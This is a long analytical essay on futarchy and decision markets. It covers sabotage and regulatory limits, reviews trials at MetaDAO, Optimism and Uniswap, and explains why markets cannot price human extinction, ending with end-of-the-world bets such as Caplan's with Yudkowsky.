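Someone who can damage a company can already profit by betting that its share price will fall. Hanson argues that such sabotage almost never happens. His closest example in the futarchy paper is Roger Duronio, a PaineWebber employee who in 2002 bet about $20,000 on a fall in the company's shares and set off a malicious program in a thousand of its computers. The program caused $3 million of damage, but the share price did not fall and the authorities soon caught him. Overcoming Bias' *Market Sabotage is Rare* describes a European chief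 executive who was poisoned in 2010 by someone betting against his company's shares. He survived, and the poisoner was caught. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 looked for people who had profited from advance knowledge of them and found none.

Hanson concludes that sabotage succeeds only for people who can trade with their own money, do the damage themselves and feel safe from detection. He expects less of it in prediction markets than in stock markets, because prediction markets usually have much less money at stake. Changing a futarchy decision through sabotage would be harder still, because the saboteur would face the same obstacles as someone trying to distort the welfare measure W.

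A successful saboteur who was never caught would not appear in this evidence. Hanson acknowledges that there could be a substantial risk with events that are much easier to influence than a company's share price. That covers many contracts on today's exchanges, and some of the narrow measures that futarchy would use for small decisions. An arsonist could ruin a stadium's profits but do little to national GDP. Hanson's main safeguard is making sure that investigators can subpoena trading records. This is compatible with the anonymous trading he wants for junior employees only if the exchange knows who they are.

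Bettors can also try to change the record of an event after it has happened. In 2026, people threatened a journalist over how a bet would settle, because his reporting could affect which side won. Even bettors who meant no harm when they placed a bet have a reason to do this. Hanson's plan to use the median of several agencies helps, because with five agencies someone would have to intimidate three. But in a national welfare market, large sums would depend on published statistics for decades, and the people who compile them would need protection for as long.

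### Bets on war and death in the United States

When the strikes on Iran killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, Kalshi cancelled wagers on his leaving power instead of paying them in full, because it did not want people to profit from a death. Some traders objected that they had correctly predicted his departure. An exchange can refuse to list a contract on a leader's death, but a contract on whether he leaves office may still let traders bet on it.

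American law does not ban all such contracts outright. Under what lawyers call the Special Rule, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator, can prohibit certain event contracts. Legal 500's *CFTC Moves To Draw The Line Between Event Contracts And Casino-Style Gambling* (2026) explains that the contract must involve unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or something similar, and the CFTC must find it contrary to the public interest.

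In June 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) proposed restrictions on bets related to war and terrorism, according to PYMNTS's *CFTC Looks to Curb War-Related Prediction Market Bets* (2026). In December it approved a 90-day review process, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026). The process covers contracts involving the five activities listed in the Special Rule, and the CFTC can add similar activities later. It can block a contract it finds contrary to the public interest.

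Death is not on the list, so although a contract on a leader's murder would count as assassination, one on his death from old age would not obviously fall into any category. In October the CFTC separately proposed a rule stating that event contracts, including those on politics and the weather, are swaps, a type of derivative that it regulates. This would help settle a dispute with the states, which regulate gambling, over who has authority over them.

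These rules would affect futarchy whenever a decision involved war. A market in W conditional on NATO declaring a no-fly zone would pay according to national welfare, but the CFTC might well treat it as a contract involving war because its condition is a military act. A 90-day review would take much longer than the one or two weeks of trading Hanson proposes. A government that wanted to use such markets in a crisis would probably need Congress or the CFTC to exempt them.

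## Trials of decision markets

American regulators once allowed conditional markets on a political choice. The CFTC had given the University of Iowa a letter permitting it to run small real-money election markets, because their main purpose was teaching. In February 1996 these markets let people bet on how each possible Republican nominee would do against President Bill Clinton.

### Rating the Republicans of 1996

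For each possible nominee, the exchange listed two contracts. If the Republicans nominated that person, one paid $1 times the Republican share of the two-party vote and the other paid $1 times the Democratic share. Otherwise both paid nothing. Suppose the contracts for Bob Dole cost 38 cents and 42 cents. Because the two vote shares add up to one, the pair pays $1 if the party nominates Dole. Dividing 38 cents by the pair's total price of 80 cents gives his forecast vote share if nominated, 47.5%, a defeat by five points.

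*Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems* (Berg and Rietz, 2003) examines market forecasts of how possible Republican nominees would do against Clinton in the 1996 US presidential election. Over 39 days, Clinton's forecast lead over Dole averaged 5.2 points, and Dole was ahead on only one day, by 0.3 points. Forecasts for the other Republicans varied much more but on average showed a narrow win, and at least one of them always looked stronger than Dole. The party nominated Dole, and he lost by 9.2 points. Berg and Rietz conclude that Republicans could have used the prices to pick a better nominee.

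The traders were right that Dole would lose in 1996, but nobody can check whether another nominee would have done better. When several prices are fluctuating, the highest one on any day is likely to be too high. The party would also have nominated Steve Forbes only if he had started winning primaries, so the prices of his contracts reflected how he would do if he were more popular than he was at the time. The market was also tiny, with just under 9,000 contracts traded, none worth more than $1.

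Berg and Rietz also looked at Colin Powell, who announced in November 1995 that he would not run. There was no conditional contract on him, so they compared two ordinary markets. Each one-point rise in the chance that Powell's name would be put forward at the convention was associated with a 0.04-point fall in Clinton's chance of winning. If that relationship had held until Powell's name was certain to be put forward, Clinton's chance would have dropped from about 45% to 41%. This modestly supports their claim that Powell would have been a strong candidate, although someone whose name is put forward may not be nominated.

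Parties still choose nominees without market prices that estimate each contender's odds of winning if nominated. In 2026, 600 Democratic delegates in Maine had to replace a Senate nominee who had dropped out, and Blockworks, a crypto news company, suggested that they would want to see those odds.

### Ledyard's experiments and the Pentagon's market

In a laboratory the experimenter knows the right answer and can measure how well a market did. The economist John Ledyard ran experiments on ways to pool a group's knowledge about several linked events, and Hahn and Tetlock introduce the results in *Information Markets* (2006). Some groups forecast three events and others eight. If each event either happens or doesn't, three events have 8 possible combinations and eight have 256, which is far more than a small group can trade one by one. In some sessions people traded in an ordinary auction, or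 stated probabilities and earned money under a scoring rule. In others they could use contingent contracts, whose payoffs depend on combinations of events.

Hahn and Tetlock conclude from this work that markets do well when many traders hold scattered pieces of information. Markets do badly when trading large amounts is expensive, or when one or two people hold most of the information. Many questions a government would put to a market are of the second kind. Ledyard also warned that markets are harder to design when traders have a stake in the decision itself.

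Ledyard and Hanson worked on the Policy Analysis Market, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began funding in 2001. Traders would have bet on political developments in the Middle East, including combinations of events, such as unrest in one country if there was war in another. The developers compared several designs, and those that allowed bets on combinations did better than one that handled events separately. They planned for about 10,000 users.

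Nobody ever traded on the Policy Analysis Market, the only decision-related market that a national government had come close to opening. On 28 July 2003 two senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, held a press conference and denounced the project as betting on atrocities. The sample screens on its website had included, in a small corner, the assassination of Yasser Arafat and the overthrow of the king of Jordan. The Pentagon cancelled the market within a day, and the head of the responsible office resigned. Hahn and Tetlock defend the idea but concede that a market on terrorism might not have worked, because prices could have revealed security plans to terrorists and terrorists could have profited by betting on their own plans. The episode shows that a few examples on a web page can provoke enough political opposition to end such a market, but it doesn't show how well the market would have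 forecast events.

Later attempts to interest decision makers had little more success. Asterisk reports that the forecasting site Metaculus has asked its users what would happen if a given policy were adopted, but that policymakers have not used the answers. Hanson blames office politics. He wrote on Overcoming Bias in April 2026 that organisations willing to run trials had been hard to find, and that some had started running them only in the last few years.

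### MetaDAO

Most of those trials are in decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. A DAO runs largely through code on a blockchain, and people who hold its tokens vote on its decisions much as shareholders do. These votes work poorly. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (Strnad, 2025) cites a study which found that in 17 of 21 DAOs, fewer than ten token holders or delegates controlled a majority of votes. *Crypto's most controversial governance idea is making a comeback* (Weiss, 2026) reports that by June 2026 some crypto investors wanted to try DAOs again with different rules. Futarchy had a better chance in DAOs than in a parliament because few people defended the existing system.

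MetaDAO, which started on the Solana blockchain in November 2023, is the longest-running example. When someone makes a proposal, the token trades in two conditional markets, "pass" and "fail". If the average "pass" price over the trading period exceeds the average "fail" price by a set margin, the code carries out the proposal. W is the price of the token, so no agency has to measure it afterwards. The design is close to Hanson's plan for using markets to decide whether to dismiss a chief executive.

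By early 2025 MetaDAO had run 62 decisions for nine organisations, including itself, according to Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy*. Since May 2024 these markets had attracted $2.26 million in 10,318 trades, or about $54,000 for each decision. Galaxy is a crypto investment firm, so it is not a neutral observer, but its figures are unflattering. Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* says that trading on proposals rose from $205,000 in the third quarter of 2025 to $3.6 million in the fourth.

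Much of that growth came from new projects that raised money through MetaDAO and used its markets from the start. The number of these projects rose from two to eight in that quarter, and six sales of new tokens raised $18.7 million. defiprime's *Futard.io and the Futarchy Bet* (2026) explains that a project's team needs the market's approval to spend more than a monthly cap. Blockworks Research's *Futarchy everywhere* reports that a rival, Umia, was copying the model on two other blockchains in 2026.

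One decision, listed in Blockworks' *MetaDAO Token Transparency Filing*, was a pay deal that gives the two founders 2% of the token supply for every $1 billion added to the market value, up to 10%. Another was to hire Hanson as an adviser for 0.1% of the supply. The German crypto site BTC-ECHO reports in *Der META-Token im Investment-Check* that markets have also approved paying out a project's treasury against its founders' wishes.

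Markets are much better at judging proposals that would change a token's price a lot than those that would barely change it. Suppose a project holds $1 of cash per token, but the token trades at 60 cents because investors expect the team to waste the money. The token is worth about $1 if a proposal to return the cash passes and 60 cents if it fails, a gap too large to mistake for noise. Hiring an adviser for 0.1% of the supply would likely have a much smaller effect. Traders may have judged that Hanson's advice, or the publicity, was worth more than that to MetaDAO, but a few careless trades could have produced the same result, and nobody can observe what would have happened without him.

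The token price is also an awkward measure of the markets' performance. According to Strnad, the right decision for a DAO with purely economic aims is arguably the one that maximises the token's market price. But then traders determine both the forecast and the measure of success. If they overvalue publicity, a publicity stunt will raise the price and look like a good decision until the enthusiasm fades. MetaDAO's own token rose more than fivefold in late 2025 on news of a new trading system, while the crypto market as a whole was shrinking. Investors evidently liked the company, but the rise is weak evidence of whether its markets had approved the right proposals.

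According to Blockworks, any three of MetaDAO's six key holders can cancel or remove a proposal in some circumstances. This is a sensible precaution for young software, but it means that MetaDAO has not tested what happens when nobody can overrule the markets.

### Optimism's contest with its own committee

The most informative trial took place in 2025 at Optimism, which runs a blockchain built on top of Ethereum. Optimism's Grants Council normally awards money to projects. For one round, forecasters using a system built by a company, Butter, chose five projects from a list of 22, and the Council chose five from the same list. Each winner would receive 100,000 OP, Optimism's token. W was the rise over 84 days in the value of deposits that a project held on the Superchain, Optimism's family of blockchains.

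Forecasters traded with play money, and the best could win real tokens. After removing 4,122 suspected bots, Optimism counted 430 forecasters and 5,898 trades. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* gives the two rankings, which differed like this:

| Project | Forecast rise in deposits | Forecasters' rank | Council's rank | Grant came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket Pool | $59M | 1 | 2 | Forecasters |
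| SuperForm | $48M | 2 | 3 | Forecasters |
| Balancer & Beets | $47M | 3 | 6 | Forecasters |
| Avantis | $44M | 4 | below 10 | Forecasters |
| Polynomial | $41.2M | 5 | below 10 | Forecasters |
| Silo | $41.2M | 6 | 8 | Council |
| Extra Finance | $39.7M | 7 | 1 | Council |
| Reservoir | $38.8M | 8 | 5 | Council |
| Gyroscope | $37.4M | 10 | 4 | Council |

Deposits in the forecasters' five projects grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the Council's top five. Optimism attributes the difference mainly to Balancer & Beets, which only the forecasters chose. The forecasters picked the two best performers and the worst. Optimism concludes that futarchy did at least as well as the Council. It also cautions that only three projects on each list were not on the other, and that the gap between the methods may be narrower than it looks because Balancer & Beets missed the Council's top five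 by one point.

The forecasts were poor. The five chosen projects were forecast to gain about $239 million in total, but a commenter on Optimism's forum put the actual gain at about $31 million. Rocket Pool, the favourite, stayed at zero. Some people seem to have expected the measure to count Rocket Pool's token wherever it was deposited, but it counted only deposits in Rocket Pool itself. Even the projects' own estimates were lower than the forecasters'.

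Optimism suspects that play money caused the errors, because nobody lost anything by being too hopeful. Servan-Schreiber, who has run prediction markets for 25 years, says in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (2026) that one of his experiments showed that play-money markets can forecast well. Other features of the contest could explain the errors. The top ten forecasts all lay between $37 million and $59 million, which suggests that traders stayed near the system's starting point. Projects and their supporters could also buy the projects' contracts to win a grant. Three quarters of a forecaster's final ranking depended on percentage profit, according to Optimism's *Announcing Forecaster Rewards*. Prizes awarded this way favour people who stake everything on a long shot.

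The Council was also an odd benchmark. One participant in the forum discussion, speaking from the Council's side, said that its members had received "names on a spreadsheet" with no plans for how the money would be spent, and had left some of their votes blank. He thought projects picked at random would have made a better comparison. Optimism answered that the Council had been free to ask for its usual applications. When another futarchy project came up for the next season, a contributor to *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance* objected that the exercise had turned the Council into a trader, when its job was to assess how projects would use their grants.

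A deeper problem was that forecasters estimated how much each project's deposits would rise if it received a grant, but not how much they would rise without one. A project that was already growing fast would top such a list even if the grant made no difference to it.

Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* suggests that this may have happened. It compared projects just above and just below the cutoff, where luck largely decides who wins. The fifth and sixth projects had prices of 0.41237 and 0.41201, too close to pass any version of Hanson's "clearly higher" test. Projects with grants seemed to do better, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for each project's earlier growth.

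This is the most careful analysis of any futarchy trial, but it wrongly counts all 17 projects that the forecasters did not choose as unfunded. Optimism's own table shows that the Council gave the same grant to five of them, including Silo, which ranked sixth. Comparing Polynomial with Silo therefore compares two funded projects, which would hide any real effect.

### Butter's market with real money

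The foundation behind the crypto exchange Uniswap ran a modified version of the experiment with Butter in July 2025. Four lending services, Compound, Euler, Morpho and Venus, competed for a $100,000 grant to attract deposits on Uniswap's blockchain. Traders bet on each service's future deposits in two conditional markets, one assuming it was funded and one assuming it was not, and the grant went to the service with the largest gap between the two forecasts. This is much closer to Hanson's design, because it rewards projects for the difference the grant would make.

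Geer (2025), writing for the foundation, reports that 29 forecasters traded more than $70,000 over five days. Morpho won and spent the grant on rewards for its users. A month later its deposits averaged $207 million, 11.8% above the forecast, which implies a forecast of about $185 million. This forecast was far more accurate than those in Optimism's contest. But Morpho's "not funded" market was cancelled when Morpho won, so nobody knows whether its deposits would have reached $207 million without the grant. If they would have, the grant was wasted despite the accurate forecast.

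Geer also names insider bias as a danger. The four teams knew far more than anyone else about their own plans, and only $70,000 changed hands, so it was worth manipulating the prices to win a $100,000 prize. The trial was also expensive. Uniswap Foundation's *Lending Protocol Growth Grant distributed via CFMs* set aside $100,000 to subsidise trading over two planned rounds, and Uniswap Foundation (2025) lists another $250,000 committed to Butter. The second, larger round was to award two grants of $400,000, but Geer's account, published that September, covers only the first.

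### Judging a market by choices nobody made

A decision market can choose badly even when its forecasts are accurate, and it can choose well when they are not. In Optimism's trial, for example, adding $40 million to every forecast would not have changed the ranking. A choice is good if the chosen option did better than the rejected ones would have, which usually cannot be observed. Of the trials outside the laboratory, only Optimism's set out to compare the market with another way of choosing. In Butter's trial, the "not funded" forecasts for the three losing services could have been checked against their deposits. This would have shown whether traders could predict growth without a grant, but not whether the best candidate won.

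Kleros, a blockchain company, ran a small experiment in 2025 in which people bet on how much one man, Clément Lesaege, would like certain films if he watched them. Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* reports that his ratings were mostly far from the forecasts. Four of the five films scored between 23 and 37. The fifth, *Demolition Man*, which he had picked himself, scored 76 and came closest to its forecast. Kleros' explanation is that people tend to watch films they expect to enjoy, so the bets reflected the fact that he would have chosen the film, as well as the film itself. For the next session he drew up the list of candidates himself, which removes part of this bias.

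For grants, the commenter's suggestion of a random comparison is the right one. An organisation could let traders choose half of its winners, draw the rest by lot from the same list, and compare how the two halves did. This would require many grants. If traders' picks were better by a quarter of the typical spread between projects, a useful improvement, it would take about 250 grants in each half to have a good chance of detecting it. No DAO has come close to that number. Little would be lost by drawing lots only among projects that traders ranked almost equally, but this would show only the effect of the grant, not whether the ranking was any good.

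Deposit totals make the comparison harder because they are measured in dollars, so they rise with the price of ether even when nobody deposits anything. Projects also took part in several reward programmes at once, so Optimism had to discount some of its results. If an organisation with 22 projects and daily records cannot isolate the effect of one grant, a country cannot expect to identify the effect of a tariff cut from past GDP figures.

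These organisations had advantages that a country would lack. Their W was either a token price that updated every few seconds or a deposit total that anyone could read from a public ledger within one to three months. Because the wait was short, traders' money was not tied up for long and everyone could see how the forecasts turned out, but W could capture only short-term effects. A 30-day average counts deposits made to collect a reward as growth, even if users withdraw them when the reward ends. A government that settled its bets after 30 days could likewise mistake the brief boost from a pre-election tax rebate for lasting growth.

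The people affected by these trials could also leave. An investor who thinks MetaDAO's traders have made a foolish decision can sell the token immediately, and in the extreme case investors can use the market to get back their share of the treasury. Everyone involved had chosen to take part, and they mostly shared the goal of raising the token's price or the deposits. A steelworker who loses her job because traders expected a tariff cut to raise W cannot leave by selling a token, and she may never have agreed that W was the right goal.

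## Why no market can pay out on extinction

Suppose an exchange lists a contract that pays $1 if humanity is extinct by the end of 2050. If the contract wins, nobody is left to collect the dollar, so a buyer who puts the chance at 1% and a buyer who puts it at 99% should both pay nothing. Someone might buy the contract hoping to resell it, but the next buyer faces the same problem. The opposite contract, which pays $1 if humanity survives, pays in every future in which anyone could hold it, so it should sell for nearly the same price as a safe bond with the same payout and date.

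A real exchange might still show an extinction price above zero. Suppose the contract covers one year, safe bonds pay 3%, and the exchange pays no interest on deposits. Someone who sells the contract at one cent has to put up the other 99 cents and gets a dollar back a year later, a return of about 1%. Bonds pay more unless the price is above about 2.9 cents. If a few people bought the contract to make a point, the price could stay at two cents all year, whatever everyone else believed about the risk.

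### How the risk drops out of W

Few bets under futarchy would mention extinction, but the problem affects all of them. Hanson points out that any betting market's estimates assume that the market will still be there to pay. The two contracts that set the price in the N market, "pays $W if N" and "pays $1 if N", are both worthless if everyone dies, so traders ignore those futures when they value either one. Writing S for survival until the bets settle, the price is

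p(N and S) × E[W | N, S] ÷ p(N and S) = E[W | N, S]

The chance of survival cancels out, just as the chance of adoption does.

Take an invented bill. Under the status quo Q, W would be 0.60 and everyone would certainly survive. Under N, W would be 0.66 if people survived, but there is a 15% chance that the policy would kill everyone. If extinction counts as a W of 0, the expected score under N is

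0.85 × 0.66 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.561

and the country should keep Q. But the N market shows 0.66, six cents above the Q market, and the country adopts N. The price would still be 0.66 if the chance of extinction were 1% or 99%. In fact N is the better choice only if the chance of survival is above 0.60 ÷ 0.66, or about 91%.

The price would not reflect the 15% extinction risk even if every trader knew about it. Suppose some traders sell N contracts until the price falls to 0.561. Anyone who buys 1,000 contracts at that price pays $561 and receives $660 on average in the futures where she is alive to be paid, so buyers would push the price back to 0.66. The sellers would lose money on average if humanity survived, and could not collect their winnings if it didn't.

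A policy can look better because its failures are deadlier. Suppose that when N fails, everyone survives but W falls to 0.20. The bets then settle in every future, so the N price is 0.85 × 0.66 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.591, and the country rejects N. If the same failure kills everyone, the N price is 0.66 and the country adopts N.

Lotteries and subsidies help with other faults in the prices, but not with this one. With a lottery, the price estimates E[W | do(N), S], which still leaves out the futures where everyone dies. A larger subsidy raises the payment for a correct forecast, but traders who correctly forecast extinction would be dead and couldn't use the money.

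Hanson argues that rich and selfish speculators could easily approve policies that hurt the rich, because each of them has little influence over policy and much more over whether their own bets win. For the same reason, traders would help to pass a bill that might kill them. A trader who refuses to buy N contracts at 0.561 gives up $99 on every 1,000 contracts and hardly changes the result if other buyers are ready to take her place. But a trader rich enough to swing the decision alone would have a reason to refuse.

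For most bills, the bias doesn't change which price is higher. A steel tariff hardly changes the chance of extinction, so the futures missing from the N price are about equally likely under N and Q. If the chance of extinction were 10% either way, prices of 0.62 for N and 0.60 for Q should be 0.558 and 0.54, and N would still be ahead. Hanson says that if the bias were small enough, a country might prefer the simplicity of ignoring it. The ranking goes wrong only for bills that change the risk of extinction, where a wrong ranking matters most.

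Only an extinction that comes before the bets settle removes possible futures from the price. If W covers the next twenty years and the danger from N arrives in year thirty, everyone gets paid and the price still leaves out the danger, because W never included it. Legislators could extend W to forty years to include the danger, but if extinction followed, nobody would be alive to settle the bets.

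### Why a fair bet can cost 60 cents

The same effect distorts contracts on quite different subjects. One writer gave a toy model in 2025 in which a contract pays $1 if a fair die shows 4, 5 or 6. If the die shows 1, the trader dies before the bet settles, which the model treats as a refund. If she pays x for the contract, she breaks even when

x = 3/6 × $1 + 2/6 × $0 + 1/6 × x

so 5/6 of x is 50 cents, and x is $0.60. The contract wins half the time, but a trader should pay up to 60 cents for it. Of the five rolls that she survives, three win.

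Death is not really a refund, as the writer admits, because she could have spent the money before she died. If she counts her stake as lost, the contract is worth 50 cents to her today. But a bond that pays $1 at the same time is worth 83 cents, ignoring interest, because it is also worthless if the die shows 1. The contract is worth 0.50 ÷ 0.83 = 0.60 of a bond. Futarchy's prices are fractions of such an asset, so they contain the same error.

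For any event E, with X standing for extinction before the bet settles, the price is

Pr(E) × [1 − Pr(X | E)] ÷ [1 − Pr(X)]

which equals the chance of E given survival. Events that make extinction less likely look more probable than they are, and events that make it more likely look less probable. Over short periods the effect is tiny. The writer assumed a 3% chance of extinction from AI during 2025, which would drop to 0.2% if China invaded Taiwan and cut off the supply of advanced chips. That would raise the price of a nine-cent contract on an invasion to about 9.3 cents, which fees could easily swallow. The effect grows with time, because a 1% annual risk adds up to 18% over twenty years, and futarchy's bets could stay open that long.

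### What ordinary prices might show

Traders in shares and bonds also ignore the futures in which everyone dies, but prices might still react to the risk, because people who expect to die soon have less reason to save. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that real interest rates would rise if people expected AI powerful enough to transform the economy, whether they thought it would make them rich or kill them. In their baseline calculation, the real interest rate equals the rate of economic growth plus 1% for impatience, so if growth rose from 2% to 30%, the interest rate would rise from 3% to 31%. A yearly risk of extinction works much like extra impatience, so a 2% risk would raise the rate from 3% to about 5%.

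That would be a striking change, since real rates in their data have never gone above 5%. But 4% growth with no extinction risk would also give a rate of 5%. A government that saw the rate rise could not tell whether traders expected a boom or extinction, and it would want to respond to them in opposite ways.

Interest rates also probably wouldn't rise in time. A trader who knew that the world would end in 2030 could bet on higher rates today, but she would profit only if other people came to agree with her while she could still spend the money. They might agree about an asteroid that astronomers could track for years, but probably not about a danger that experts dispute until the end. Pension funds and other large institutions that hold bonds for decades are also unlikely to sell them in anticipation of extinction.

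A commenter on the essay *Futarchy Fix* suggests looking at commodity prices instead. If everyone knew of a 10% chance of extinction on a particular date, people should pay 10% less for perishable food delivered after that date than for food delivered before it. The reply is that a trader who spotted a mistake in these prices would gain very little, because even if the disaster came, she would only have planned her consumption slightly better. Speculators usually correct wrong prices because they can make a lot of money by doing so, so hardly anyone would bother to correct these.

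### Disasters that leave somebody alive

Not every catastrophe makes money worthless. *Futarchy Fix* treats extinction as the extreme case of a general rule. If a dollar would be worth half as much to people after some event, the odds of that event implied by the market are half the true odds. Suppose a disaster has a 20% chance of happening, which is odds of 1 to 4. The table uses invented values for a dollar after the disaster, compared with a dollar if it doesn't happen:

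| Situation after the disaster | Value of a dollar | Price of a contract that pays $1 if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is alive | 0 | 0 cents |
| Most courts and banks have gone | 0.1 | 2 cents |
| Money buys half as much | 0.5 | 11 cents |
| Money works as before | 1 | 20 cents |
| Money works, and people are much poorer | 2 | 33 cents |

Bets on survivable disasters, in the last row, can have the opposite error and make the risk look larger than it is. People need money more than usual after a bad earthquake or a deep recession, so beforehand they will pay extra for a contract that delivers it then, as they do for insurance.

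If money would keep some of its value after a disaster, a government can correct the market price. For example, if the price implies odds of 1 to 8 and people know that a dollar would be worth half as much after the disaster, the true odds are 1 to 4. *Futarchy Fix* suggests estimating the future value of money from conditional bets on it. The correction fails for extinction because the price implies odds of zero, and zero multiplied by any correction is still zero.

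A collapse that destroys courts and money is almost as hard to price as extinction, even if most people live through it. Suppose that N has a 15% chance of causing such a collapse, that W would then be 0.05, and that a dollar would be worth a tenth of its usual value. The N price is

(0.85 × 0.66 + 0.15 × 0.1 × 0.05) ÷ (0.85 + 0.15 × 0.1) = 0.65

so N still beats 0.60. If money kept its full value, the price would be 0.57 and N would fail. The shares in a stock index fund that Hanson might use for payment would be worth very little after a collapse, because the companies behind them would have collapsed too.

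The value of a bet after a disaster also depends on who holds it. One Australian has explained that he was tempted to bet on nuclear war but never did. He expected his government to keep working after one better than almost any other, so a winning bet would have been worth more to him than to most people. But the contracts paid in US dollars, which might be worthless by then. If traders like him stay out, the remaining traders are those to whom a payment after a nuclear war would be worth least.

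In *Bets on an Extreme Future*, Fox argues that bets would also be hard to settle in an extreme utopia. If everyone had all they wanted, money would be worthless, as it would be after extinction. A policy with a small chance of an enormous success would then be priced too low, because that success would also drop out of the average. Fox had made a bet with Hanson about which kind of artificial intelligence would first overtake humans, one based on copies of human brains or one built some other way. The loser owes whatever $3,000 invested in a stock index fund at the time of the bet is worth when the bet is settled. They agreed to cancel the bet if its terms made little sense by then, so each has a reason to think only about futures that are still fairly recognisable.

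### Why optimists are not corrected

Even if every bet paid in full, markets would still be slow to correct traders who underestimate the chance of a rare disaster. Those traders make a little money each year until the disaster happens, while traders who greatly overestimate the chance lose a little each year and eventually give up or run out of money. Markets pool information well partly because they take money from people who are wrong, but with rare disasters they do this promptly only to people who overestimate the risk.

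Suppose a disaster that most people would survive has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a contract that pays $1 if it happens that year sells for half a cent. That is half its fair price, so selling it is a mistake. But there is a 74% chance that thirty years pass without the disaster, and someone who sells 1,000 contracts a year then earns $150 without a loss. If the disaster happens, she loses $995 that year. By then she may have looked like an excellent forecaster for decades, and other traders may have copied her.

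The buyers in this example are right, but they lose $5 a year for as long as nothing happens. After thirty years without a disaster, nobody can tell from the trading record whether they were right or alarmist. So when the price is too low, people who estimate the risk correctly lose money in those years, as do people who exaggerate it. Buyers also have to wait for one unlikely payment, while a seller can spread her money across many unrelated disasters and rarely suffer a large loss. Cautious people will therefore find it easier to bet against disasters than on them.

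Markets might handle storms better than nuclear wars, even though people can settle bets after both, because storms are frequent enough that traders who underestimate the risk lose money within a few years. Traders who ignore the risk of extinction never face this correction, because they would lose their bets only if extinction happened, and then no one would be left to collect.

### Traders who care about more than money

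One reader replied to Fox that a personal bet on humanity going extinct before 2040 is a bet that either humanity or the bettor will be dead by then. A trader who cares about her heirs can overcome half of this problem, because her estate can collect if she dies and other people survive. But if everyone dies, no heirs are left to collect. Her concern for them therefore gives her a strong reason to vote against a dangerous policy but no reason to bet against it.

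Rewarding forecasters with reputation has the same problem. Metaculus gives forecasters scores instead of money and encourages them to report their true beliefs on questions where extinction distorts the incentives. Many may do so, but a forecaster who cared only about her score would always put the chance of extinction at zero, because that answer scores best in every future where anyone can look up her score.

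People who care about the truth for its own sake could change the price, but they would need a large share of the market's money. Suppose they value N contracts at the true 0.561 while everyone else values them at 0.66, and the bill needs a two-cent lead to pass. If the price is an average of traders' valuations weighted by their money, as in Smart and colleagues' approximation, the truth-tellers need about 40% of the money to lower it to 0.62 and stop the bill. With 10%, they would lower it by only one cent.

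They could do it with about 6% of the money if they traded as though W would certainly be 0 under N. The refund rule would protect them, as it protected the steel firms that bet against the tariff cut, but the price would no longer be an honest forecast of W. Supporters of the bill could push the price back up in the same way, and the result would depend on which side was richer.

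## Bets that stand in for extinction

Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out, so anyone who wants a market forecast of extinction has to trade something else. The simplest substitute is a bet that pays the person who expects extinction up front and pays the other bettor later, if humanity survives.

### Paying the pessimist first

In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan sent $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who expects uncontrolled AI to destroy humanity. Under the terms in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless uncontrolled AI has ended the world by the start of 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface then. The debt passes to Yudkowsky's main heir, provided the heir inherits more than $200.

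Suppose a pessimist receives an amount A now and repays R after T years if humanity survives. If r is the real interest rate and p is the chance of extinction, she breaks even when

A = (1 − p) × R ÷ (1 + r)^T

which gives

p = 1 − A × (1 + r)^T ÷ R

The bettor who expects extinction receives $100 now and repays $200 in 13 years if humanity survives. At a real interest rate of 2%, $100 grows to $129.40 by 2030, so the bettor breaks even if the probability of extinction is 1 − 129.4 ÷ 200, or about 35%. The break-even probability is 17% at a rate of 4% and about zero at 5.5%, because $100 would double by 2030 anyway.

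So someone who thinks extinction is more than 35% likely is better off taking the bet than doing nothing. But if she can borrow at 2%, a promise to repay $200 in 2030 would get her $155 today, compared with $100 from the bet, so she should take the loan instead, however likely she thinks extinction is.

The bet reveals even less about the optimist. Caplan could have put his $100 into bonds at 2% and had $129 in 2030, whereas Yudkowsky's promise is worth $200. Both are worthless if everyone dies, so even a lender who thought extinction was 90% likely would prefer the promise to the bonds. Caplan calls it mainly a bet that real interest rates stay below 5.5%. If many lenders competed to make such bets, they would push the repayment down to about $129 plus a premium for the risk of default, and the repayment would contain no more information about extinction than ordinary interest rates do.

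The terms of such a bet are evidence of the pessimist's beliefs only when he cannot borrow more cheaply. In 2024 Greg Colbourn, who supports the campaign group PauseAI, arranged for another man to give the group €10,000. Colbourn owes €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. The real interest rate is about 21% a year, and with a real discount rate of 2% the bet breaks even at a 46% chance of extinction. Colbourn's own estimate was close to 50%. When others pointed out that a loan would be cheaper, he replied that banks had turned him down because his income was small and irregular, and that his main aim was to show how seriously he took the danger. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* describes a similar bet that Caplan made with Colbourn in 2026, paying $250 for $500 plus inflation by 2030. Caplan thinks pessimists about AI should borrow heavily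 to enjoy their final years, but says he has never met one who claimed to be doing so.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because banks lend against income and expect regular payments, so few people can borrow large sums and repay nothing until 2030. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 40% would also expect a 60% chance of financial ruin from such a loan.

The other difficulty is that the pessimist may default. A pessimist who spends the money may be unable to repay it, but one who keeps it safe gains nothing from having it early. If Caplan expected Yudkowsky to repay in only 65% of the futures where humanity survives, the bet would be no better for him than buying bonds. Colbourn offered to bet up to $250,000 and considered using a house as security, but he had heard that courts probably wouldn't enforce the contract. A high repayment may therefore reflect doubts about whether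 the borrower will repay, rather than the borrower's fear of extinction.

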